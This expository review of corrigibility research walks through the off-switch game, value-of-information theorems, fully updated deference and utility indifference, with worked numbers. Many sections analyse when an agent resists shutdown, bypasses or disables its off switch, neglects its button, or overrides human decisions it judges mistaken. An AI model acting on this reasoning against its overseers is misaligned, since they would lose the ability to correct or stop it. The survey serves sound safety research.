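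But real choices usually close off some options while opening others, so inclusion and interiority seldom apply. Neither applies to the four-state example, because an agent in state a can't reach state off. Only permuted inclusion ranks a above off, and it guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose a as off. The guarantee also assumes symmetry between outcomes, so it again depends on how the modeller divides them.

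Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are ten outcomes and the agent has two options. It can rule out one outcome of its choice and face equal chances of the other nine, or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that gives one outcome utility 0 and the rest utility 1 does better by ruling out the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that gives one outcome utility 1 and the rest 0 does better by promoting the good one, for 0.25 instead of 0.11. A distribution that meets all three of Tarsney's conditions can put nearly all its weight on either type of agent, so which option a random agent will probably choose depends on how common each type is.

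Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little when options cannot be ranked by power. It predicts more for agents with a real chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal has reason to want such power, unless seeking it has serious downsides or the agent's prospects are already very good. The prediction is much weaker in a world where many agents hold each other in check. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

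### Resources without a count

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, use no count of goals or measure over them. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent's utility be a sum of one term per region. Suppose that the agent doesn't care about one region, that it can extract resources there without using more than it gains, and that those resources would let it do better elsewhere. Every optimal strategy then extracts resources from that region. The same holds if the agent does care about the region but would lose less utility there than it would gain elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent would not leave humans alone merely because it was indifferent to them. This conclusion assumes that the agent cares little about the region where people live, and the model takes the agent's utility function as given.

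## Uncertainty about human preferences and the incentive to defer

The agents in the theorems so far know their own reward function. Other results concern an agent that tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. If the human reaches for the off switch, the agent learns something about its own goal, so it may do better by not disabling the switch. The argument rests on an older theorem about the value of information.

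### Why free information cannot hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that making a free observation before a decision never lowers expected utility. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms finds versions of the theorem in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and in two manuscript pages Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

Suppose an agent has to choose an act a with an uncertain payoff u(a), and can first make an observation whose possible results are e. Its two options are worth

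choose now: max over a of [ Σₑ P(e) × E[u(a) | e] ]

observe first: Σₑ P(e) × [ max over a of E[u(a) | e] ]

An agent that observes before acting can choose the best act for each result, while an agent that acts now must take the same act whatever the observation would have shown. Observing first is therefore at least as good for every result, and so at least as good on average (E[max] ≥ max E). The two values are equal only if a single act is best for every possible result.

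Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet that wins or loses $1 on a horse. The horse has an even chance of winning, so betting gains nothing on average. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the horse wins with probability 0.7 if the forecast is a win and 0.3 if it is a loss. Someone who hears the tip first will bet only if the forecast is a win, and so gains 20 cents on average.

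The proof needs several conditions:

- The observation costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Observing does not change the situation or the available acts. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
- The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, then maximises expected utility, and knows in advance that it will do both.
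- The probabilities of the states do not depend on the agent's choice. The theorem can fail in evidential decision theory, where the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the state.
- The possible observations do not overlap, so the agent always knows which one it has made.

Ahmed and Salow show why the last condition matters. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points in one of 60 directions, and a glance narrows this to three neighbouring directions. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and so thinks an even number twice as likely as an odd one. Suppose a bet on odd and a bet on even each cost 60 cents and pay $1 if they win. Someone who doesn't look will decline both bets, but someone who looks will always buy the one that loses.

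Observations also differ in value, and *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) explains how to compare them when there are two possible states. Let v(p) be the highest expected utility available to an agent that gives one of the states probability p. Each act's expected utility is a straight line in p, and v is the maximum of these lines at each point, so v is convex. An observation replaces p with a new probability that equals p on average. Because v is convex, its average value after the observation is at least v(p).

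One observation is at least as valuable as a second in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first, meaning that it could be produced by adding noise to the first. Blackwell proved this for two states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and treated the general case in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to shutdown. An agent is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the agent, which has only a probability distribution over U. The agent moves first. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; defer, by proposing the action and leaving the human free to stop it; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

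| Agent's choice | If the human would stop the action | If the human would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The agent receives the same payoff as the human, so their interests don't conflict. It can have a reason to bypass the human only if the two differ in what they know or how well they choose. The agent in this game has no relevant information that the human lacks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues found that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown.

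### When the average reward is enough

Uncertainty about rewards is not enough to make an agent defer. In an ordinary MDP it makes no difference, because a policy's return is f · r, and its average over the possible reward functions is f · E[r]. Ramachandran and Amir prove in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy under uncertain rewards is the best policy for the mean reward function.

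In the four-state example, suppose the reward at b is 6 or 0 with equal probability instead of 3 for certain. The mean is still 3, so at γ = 0.9 the agent still goes to b, with an expected return of 25.2.

This shortcut assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the rewards before it chooses. If someone tells the agent b's reward at the start, it goes to b when the reward is 6, for a return of 49.5, and to off when the reward is 0, for a return of 18. The average is 33.75, which is 8.55 more than the expected return without the information. An agent that replaced the reward with its mean would assign this information no value.

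The off switch can provide this kind of information only if the human's decision depends on U. Suppose the human ignores U and allows the action with a fixed probability p. Deferring is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the agent has no reason to leave itself exposed to random shutdowns and is at best indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike.

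### The incentive to defer

Now let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Deferring is worth E[π(U)U], because an action that the human stops is worth 0. Without the human, the agent would act if E[U] is positive and otherwise switch itself off, which is worth max{E[U], 0}. The difference is the incentive to defer:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. In that case π(U)U is the same as max{U, 0}, and so

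Δ = E[max{U, 0}] − max{E[U], 0} ≥ 0

by the inequality behind Good's theorem. This is Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It adds that Δ is strictly positive if the agent thinks that U could be positive and could be negative.

For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the agent defers, a rational human allows the action when U is +10 and stops it when U is −20, so deferring has an expected value of 8. The difference, Δ, is 4, which is the expected loss the human prevents (0.2 × 20).

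The theorem holds however confident the agent is, but it does not determine the size of Δ. If the probability of −20 falls to 1 in 1,000, Δ falls to 0.02. The theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by waiting for an answer. An agent that loses more than 0.02 by waiting will act at once.

### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, deferring is then worth

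0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.2 × ε × 20 = 8 − 12ε

Acting is still worth 4, so deference stops being the best choice once ε exceeds 1/3.

| Human's error rate | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 2 | −2 |

The limit on the human's error rate ε depends on how confident the agent is. If the agent assigns probability q to the bad outcome, and acting has a positive expected value, deferring beats acting only when ε is below 2q/(1 + q). For q = 0.01, an agent that is 99% sure of being right defers only to a human who errs less than about 2% of the time. An agent that is certain about U defers only if the human is sure to choose correctly, and even then it gains nothing by deferring.

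Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

A negative Δ is consistent with Good's theorem because deferring gives the human control over the outcome as well as giving the agent free information. Suppose that at ε = 0.4 the agent could hear the human's verdict and then decide for itself. It would act even if the human objected, because the objection would more likely be a mistake than a correct warning. Its expected payoff would be 4, the same as without the verdict. The noisy verdict is a garbled version of a perfect one, so it is worth less, but its value as information can't be negative, so the loss of 0.8 comes from having to obey it.

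### Normally distributed beliefs

For their second theorem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². They use a result known as Stein's lemma. For a suitably smooth function g with slope g′,

E[U × g(U)] = μ × E[g(U)] + σ² × E[g′(U)]

The lemma follows from integration by parts, because the slope of the normal density at U is −(U − μ)/σ² times the density itself. With π in place of g, the value of deferring is

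E[π(U)U] = μ × E[π] + σ² × E[π′]

To get Δ, subtract max{μ, 0}. If μ is positive, the terms in μ combine to −μ × (1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human stops the action. If μ is negative, what remains is μ × E[π], where E[π] is the probability that the human allows it. In both cases |μ| multiplies the probability that the human overrules the agent's own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this event a correction, C, and so

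Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The second term is the loss the agent would expect if corrections were random, and the first is what it gains because they depend on the action's value. The slope π′ measures how quickly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and it matters more when the agent is more uncertain. If E[π′] is zero or negative, deferring cannot be strictly better than both alternatives.

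In the example with two outcomes, U has mean 4 and standard deviation 12. For a normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation and a perfectly rational human, the first term is 4.53 and the second 1.48, so Δ is 3.05. (A rational human's π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so E[π′] is the density of the belief at that point.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a "noisily rational" human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

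π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

At β = 0 this human is perfectly rational, and as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss. They plot the boundary at which the agent stops deferring. It has a simple formula, since Δ is positive exactly when

β < σ² / (2|μ|)

To see why, suppose μ is positive, so the agent would act if it did not defer. Compared with acting, deferring gains −U whenever the human stops the action. The density of the belief contains the factor exp(μU/σ²), and the probability of being stopped contains exp(−U/(2β)). At the boundary these factors cancel, leaving equal weight on U and −U, so gains and losses balance. The argument for negative μ is symmetrical.

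With μ = 4 and σ = 12, the boundary is at β = 18. A human with this β would allow an action worth −20 about 25% of the time and stop one worth +10 about 36% of the time. The agent should still defer to anyone more reliable (β < 18). Doubling σ would quadruple the boundary, and doubling μ would halve it.

### Uncertainty and usefulness

These formulas suggest that designers could make an agent defer more by making it less certain about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate how much value this would lose. They imagine a designer who knows how U varies across a population of customers and whose agent receives a noisy estimate of U from each one. If the designer makes the agent treat these estimates as less reliable than they are, the agent's uncertainty and Δ both increase. But the agent produces the most value on average when its uncertainty is what Bayes' rule implies, and less as its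 uncertainty rises further. Value falls faster when the agent has more actions to choose from, because it also has to decide which of them to propose.

For example, suppose the evidence supports a 99% chance of +10 and a 1% chance of −20, and the human errs 20% of the time. Acting has an expected value of 9.7, compared with 7.88 for deferring. If the designer has made the agent believe the earlier odds of 80% to 20%, it calculates 4 for acting and 5.6 for deferring, so it defers and loses 1.82 on average.

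That figure assumes that the 99% is right. A designer who suspects that the agent's evidence is misleading might gladly accept the loss, but in that case the agent should use a probability of a bad outcome higher than 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend that designers represent uncertainty accurately, because an agent is hard to correct if it is overconfident and achieves little if it is underconfident.

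### Other beliefs and other mistakes

Normally distributed beliefs and a noisily rational human are convenient assumptions that may not describe real cases. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) aim to remove both. A human with two options can only make a mistake by choosing the worse one, so the paper models an unreliable human as a player who maximises utility with some probability and minimises it otherwise. The interaction then becomes a standard game between rational players, in which chance first determines U and the human's type.

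They conclude that the agent's best choice depends on five numbers:

- p, the probability that U is at least 0
- g, the average benefit of the action when U is at least 0
- h, the average harm when U is negative
- r₊, the probability that the human allows a good action
- r₋, the probability that the human stops a bad action

Switching off is worth 0, and the other two options are worth

act: p × g − (1 − p) × h

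defer: p × r₊ × g − (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × h

(Misprints in the published theorem and its corollary lead to slightly different formulas. These follow the theorem's proof.) Acting is better than deferring when

p × (1 − r₊) × g > (1 − p) × r₋ × h

The left side is the benefit lost because the human stops good actions, and the right side is the harm avoided because the human stops bad ones.

The two kinds of mistake can differ in importance. In the example, where p = 0.8, g = 10 and h = 20, deferring beats acting when twice the fraction of good actions the human stops plus the fraction of bad actions the human allows is below 1. Deferring is therefore still better with an overcautious human who stops every bad action and 40% of good ones, or with a lenient human who stops no good actions and only 10% of bad ones.

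Wängberg and colleagues present the result as valid for any pattern of human error, but the five numbers are not always enough to calculate the value of deferring. Multiplying r₊ by g is correct if the human's mistakes about good actions are unrelated to how good those actions are, and the same condition applies to bad actions. Suppose that good actions are worth either 1 or 19 with equal probability, which keeps g at 10. The human stops every bad action, every action worth 1 and a tenth of those worth 19, so r₊ is 0.45. The formula gives deferring a value of 3.6, less than the 4 from acting. The true value is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 19 = 6.84, so the agent should defer. The noisily rational human also makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so that case requires the general expression E[π(U)U].

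Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, raise two other objections. They find it counterintuitive to describe an irrational human as someone who minimises utility, though with only two options this is mostly a matter of interpretation, since the choice probabilities are the same. Their more substantial objection is that the agent in this model never learns what the human prefers.

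In their own version, the human first tells the agent which option in each of several pairs is better, and the agent estimates a utility function from these comparisons. For instance, it might learn how much butter somebody likes in a risotto and then decide whether to try a new recipe, ask first or do nothing. The agent's uncertainty now comes from limited data instead of a designer's choice. Benavoli and colleagues again find that the agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. They also point out that error-free comparisons reveal how the human ranks the options but not how much better one is than another. Since Δ depends on the sizes of gains and losses, the agent's initial assumptions still affect whether it defers.

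Under these simple error models, a less reliable human always makes deference less attractive to a single agent, but this need not hold for two agents. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), two agents can each pick one of two moves or ask a human to choose. They are unsure whether they are in a game where each has a best move regardless of what the other does, or one where the best move depends on the other's, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs about which game they are in, an agent becomes more likely to ask as the human becomes less rational.

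## When an uncertain agent stops deferring

The theorem in favour of deference assumes more than uncertainty about U. The agent must also welcome information, hold accurate beliefs about people and know nothing relevant that the human doesn't. The theorem also covers only a single question, with no penalty for asking it. If any of these conditions fails, an agent that still tries to maximise the human's utility can have a reason to bypass its off switch.

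### Agents that avoid information

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that AI agents may not value learning. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility, but designers may prefer an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is one rule such an agent could follow. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive gain in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A function that squares the probability makes the agent cautious.

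Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The cautious agent values it at −20 + 0.9² × 30 = 4.3. It can first listen to a human who is wrong 30% of the time. If the human approves, the agent will act. If the human objects, the probability that the action is good falls to 0.79, its value falls to −1.1, and the agent will stop. Before listening, the agent values this whole plan at

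−20 + 0.97² × 20 + 0.63² × 10 = 2.8

This is less than 4.3, so the agent would rather not hear the human's opinion. An expected-utility maximiser would act regardless of what the human said, so listening would not lower its expected utility.

Agents that work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can avoid information too. Designers could choose not to build such agents, but Neth points out that many people care about risk and ambiguity and may want agents that do the same.

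Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will follow Bayes' rule. Following the rule exactly is computationally intractable in general, and a capable agent would know that its own machinery can fail. Neth argues that for any chance of failure, there is some situation where free information is harmful. For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.999 and −20 otherwise. The human's verdict on the action is always right, but the agent might reverse it. Acting at once is worth 9.97 on average. Listening is worth 9.99 if the agent understands the verdict and −0.02 if it reverses it, so a 0.2% chance of reversal is enough to make listening worse than acting at once.

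These arguments apply when the human can be wrong or when the agent decides for itself what to do with the human's decision. They do not affect the simplest version of the game, in which the human is perfectly rational and the human's decision takes effect automatically. No value of U makes either alternative better than deferring in that version, so even a very cautious agent has no reason to refuse.

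### Misleading answers

Neth's other argument applies even to agents that do value learning, because they may doubt that the human's answer reveals the human's real preferences. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about the hotel's value to her is uniform between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always matched her preferences, asking would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob therefore books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

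The calculation is the same as for a human who makes mistakes, but Neth includes more than bad judgement. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie, deceive herself or answer strategically. An agent that ignored these possibilities would do badly at tasks that require understanding people.

Neth concludes that the off-switch game does not solve the problem it was designed for. The game was appealing because designers who could not write down the right reward function could make the agent uncertain about it instead. But whether Rob asks now depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and these may be just as hard to get right. Rob may be right to ignore an unreliable answer if its prior is reasonable, but the same reasoning from a strange prior could lead an agent to carry out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

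### Errors in the agent's model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to defer. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game.

In Carey's example, only the human knows the value of θ, a reward parameter that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a sign error in the agent's code makes it calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty agent then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends, even if it is uncertain about θ and willing to learn from the human.

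In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and θ is 1. The human's payoff in these cases is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. No other case gives the human more than 2, so the expected payoff is negative. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 does not help, because the faulty agent still expects at least 2 from carrying on.

Carey then considers an agent with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown commands. The human can always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent does something else. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty agent avoids the button if it can find a route around it. A large reward for shutting down would make working agents shut down too. Designers could instead set the shutdown reward exactly equal to what the agent would have expected from continuing, but the agent would still avoid the button for even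 a tiny gain, such as from reusing the button's parts.

These results are consistent with the deference theorem, which assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when something in the agent's design is wrong. Checking the agent's model against human behaviour can miss such errors. An agent that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one may predict the human's choices perfectly, as it understands them, and still always take the bad action. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove it.

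### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game gives the agent three options, but a real agent might also be able to refuse to shut down, keep studying people and decide later. According to *The Veto Variable*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an agent with other sources of information might do this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, develops the point into a general objection in *updated deference*.

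Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an agent that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when a programmer reaches for the off switch, it concludes that blue is wrong. If it guesses between the other two, or makes half of each, it expects half of the maximum value. If people would achieve 60% of the maximum on their own, shutting down is better than guessing. But the agent can expect 100% if it resists, finds out which product people want and makes that.

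An agent that has learned everything it expects to learn has no further reason to defer, and one that foresees reaching this point has a reason to resist shutdown now. Designers cannot avoid this problem by making human behaviour uninformative. The agent defers because what people do depends on what is valuable, and it can learn by watching them for the same reason.

Freedman and Gleave (2022) show in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that a similar incentive appears if the off-switch game has many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the human responds to the agent's first proposal by telling it to shut down. The agent has a second idea, with a 10% chance of being worth 1 per round. Staying on to ask about it has an expected value of 9.9, compared with 0 for obeying. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down", so that an order to shut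 down implies that no other idea is worth trying. They also note that their disobedient agents typically pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, replied to the MIRI argument in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell said that an agent will act cautiously and ask permission while it is uncertain. He added that if it ends up with a utility function that is only 0.1% wrong, people will probably still do far better than they would on their own. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when more evidence is not worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule that people can currently state to settle on values far from human ones. On this view, even a perfect rule would produce an agent that does what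 people want but that they could not correct.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that they disagree about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so an agent whose prior excludes the truth will never find it. The effect of a small error depends on how it is distributed across outcomes. If the agent's utility for every outcome is off by at most 0.1% of the full range of utilities, its favourite outcome is worse than the best one by at most 0.2% of that range. But if its utilities are right for 99.9% of outcomes and wildly wrong for the rest, it may choose an outcome it has badly misjudged.

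### When the agent knows something the human does not

Even a perfectly rational human can make a bad decision for lack of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore models a situation that each player observes only in part. The human and the AI still share a payoff, and each knows the other's policy.

In one example, the AI helps a human delete files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

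| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. The human cannot tell which code the AI has, so running the code is worth −1 on average under version 1.0 and +2 under version 2.0. The human therefore approves only under version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best policy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The human again approves only under version 2.0, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI loses 1 when it runs legacy code on the wrong system, but it gains 3 when the code suits the system. The human would have blocked the code in that second case.

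Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and that never deferring is optimal if the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human sees only the first digit, the AI does best by always asking, which gives a payoff of 1. If the human sees the full number, always asking gives 7/6, but running one type of code without asking gives 4/3.

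This happens because a question also conveys information. In the first example, the human can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Giving the AI a limited channel for sending messages can increase the need for such signals. In the next table, the AI sees the column and the human sees the row. Columns A₁ and A₂ each have probability 0.05, and A₃ has probability 0.9. The rows are equally likely. Each entry is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of its column, so averaging over the rows gives the expected payoff.

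| Human sees | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B₂ | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B₃ | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| B₄ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

(Garber and colleagues have 1 in place of 1.5, but always deferring then ties for best when there are two messages.)

With no messages, the AI does best to defer every time. The human approves only in row B₄, and the payoff is 30/4 = 7.5. If the AI can send one of two messages, it does best to tell the human whether it sees A₁ or A₂, because confusing them lowers the payoff so much. That leaves no message for A₃, so the AI acts without asking when it sees A₃. The payoff rises to 9.875, compared with 9.75 for the best policy that always defers, but the AI now defers only 10% of the time. With three messages, it can report everything it sees, so it always defers again, and the payoff is 10.375.

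Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives deference strict priority over the task reward and proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. This priority can lower the payoff. In the file example, always asking reduces it by 0.75 on average when no messages can be sent.

### Noisy comparisons and incomparable options

Benavoli and colleagues describe a signalling game in which the agent learns from the human's pairwise comparisons. They model the human's limited rationality as random noise added to each option's utility before the comparison.

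| Human | Agent certain of the utilities | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Noisy | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the numbers |

To see how uncertainty makes the difference, let m be the agent's estimate of how much better its proposal is than the status quo, and s the standard deviation of its belief. Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise in the human's comparison, and let S² = s² + τ². The paper's formulas then give an incentive to defer of

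Δ = (s²/S) × φ(m/S) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/S)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With m = 4, s = 12 and τ = 16, Δ is about 1.1, so the agent defers. An agent with the same estimate but no uncertainty (s = 0) has a Δ of −1.6. It regards every objection as a mistake.

Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. An agent that kept only its best estimate of the utilities never deferred, while three methods that approximated the full range of uncertainty sometimes did. If asking the human lowers the agent's payoff, an agent that is certain of the utilities stops deferring even to a rational human, because deferring no longer ties with not deferring, as it does in the table.

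Sometimes a human can't rank two options because each is better in a different way. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that forcing such a person to choose makes them look irrational. Suppose an employee must either refund a customer at once, which is quick, or inspect the product first, which may save money. If the employee weighs speed and cost differently from day to day, their choices will change too. An agent that assumes a single utility function will interpret these changes as noise and become less willing to defer.

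The remedy is to let people say that neither option is better and to have the agent learn several utility functions. In the signalling game with several utilities, if the agent is uncertain, no alternative is better than deferring to a rational human on every utility function. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because the agent may also be unable to rank deferring above acting.

### When overriding serves the human

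*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate in which Smitha Milli and colleagues argued that an agent's refusal to defer is desirable and Carey argued that it is a flaw. Their positions are compatible because Milli's theorem, as Carey reports it, assumes that the agent has the correct probabilities for the human's reward. Under that assumption, the agent's departures from the human's instructions cannot lower the expected reward.

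| Reason for not deferring | Effect on the human's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The human's answers are unreliable, and the agent's beliefs are correct | Raises it |
| The agent has information that it cannot pass on | Raises it |
| Asking costs more than the answer is worth | Raises it |
| The agent has finished learning | Raises it if the agent learned the right goal, and can lower it greatly otherwise |
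| The agent's reward formula or prior is wrong | Can lower it greatly |
| The agent mistakes conflicting preferences for noise | Can lower it |
| The agent is more cautious about risk than the human | Can lower it |

"Raises it" refers only to the payoff in the model. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff may still act against their wishes.

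An agent with a wrong prior cannot tell that it belongs in the lower half of the table, where the losses can be much larger than the gains in the upper half. Suppose Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time. On average, booking without asking gains 0.32 if Rob's beliefs are correct, but loses 12 if the hotel's value to Alice is really uniform between −50 and 50. A designer who thinks the chance of such an error is above 2.6% should want Rob to ask. Rob would also ask if its prior gave the uniform distribution the same probability as the designer does.

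## Preference axioms that make an agent care about its shutdown button

An agent that defers to a human because the human has information it needs will stop deferring once it no longer needs that information. Before the off-switch game, Soares and colleagues had tried to design a utility function under which the agent gains nothing by interfering with its shutdown button, whatever it believes about people. Thornley later used axioms about preferences to show why many useful agents would interfere with the button.

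### Making an agent indifferent to its button

In Soares and colleagues' model of the shutdown problem, let a₁ and a₂ be the agent's actions before and after it sees whether somebody has pressed the button, and let N and S be the programmers' utility functions for normal operation and for shutdown. The simplest design uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. If the agent expects a utility of 10 from normal operation and 2 from shutdown, it will give up some utility to choose an a₁ that makes a press less likely. If it expected 20 from shutdown, it would give up some utility to make a press more likely.

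Designers could try to set both values to 10, but the value of normal operation changes as the agent acts and learns. An agent that won a lottery, for example, would have more to lose from shutdown. The correction therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. The idea of indifference comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagines somebody with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator or of the person holding it. Soares and colleagues' version gives the agent

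- N if nobody presses the button
- S + f(a₁) if somebody does

where

f(a₁) = E[N | no press, a₁] − E[S | press, a₁]

Adding f to the value of shutdown cancels the expected value of S and leaves E[N | no press, a₁]. The agent then expects the same utility with or without a press, so the probability of a press doesn't affect how it ranks its actions.

In the example, f is 8. Suppose the agent can cut the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, but doing so lowers its utility from normal operation by 0.1. Without the correction, this raises its expected utility from 6 to 9.11. With the correction, its expected utility falls from 10 to 9.9, so it doesn't interfere with the button. If somebody presses the button, the agent still shuts down, because f does not depend on a₂ and so doesn't affect which a₂ is best under S.

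However, the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would lower N from 10 to 9.99. If the machines can't stop, a press leads to an accident, and S is −1,000 instead of 2. The correction rises from 7.99 to 1,010, so the agent expects 10 from unstoppable machines and 9.99 from safe ones, and it chooses the unstoppable ones. Soares and colleagues prove that it makes this choice however small the gain in N and however large the damage. Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces the flaw to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, because anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the correction by the same amount. An agent that could rewrite its own code would drop its shutdown function for the same reason.

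The correction also gives the agent a strange motive to press the button. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but they consider it harder to fix the agent's lack of a motive to maintain the button.

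Fixing the weights on the two utility functions does not help either. Arbital describes an agent that always gives normal operation a weight of 0.75. If it buys a lottery ticket and commits to pressing its shutdown button unless the ticket wins, it behaves as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had more success with a narrower problem, in which people sometimes interrupt a simple learning agent. According to Arbital, a standard Q-learning agent does not learn to avoid interruptions, because it values each state by the best action available there, even if somebody forced it to take another. A Sarsa agent learns from the actions it actually took, so it may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, but a small change to the algorithm prevents this. These results assume that the agent cannot modify itself.

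### Thornley's six axioms

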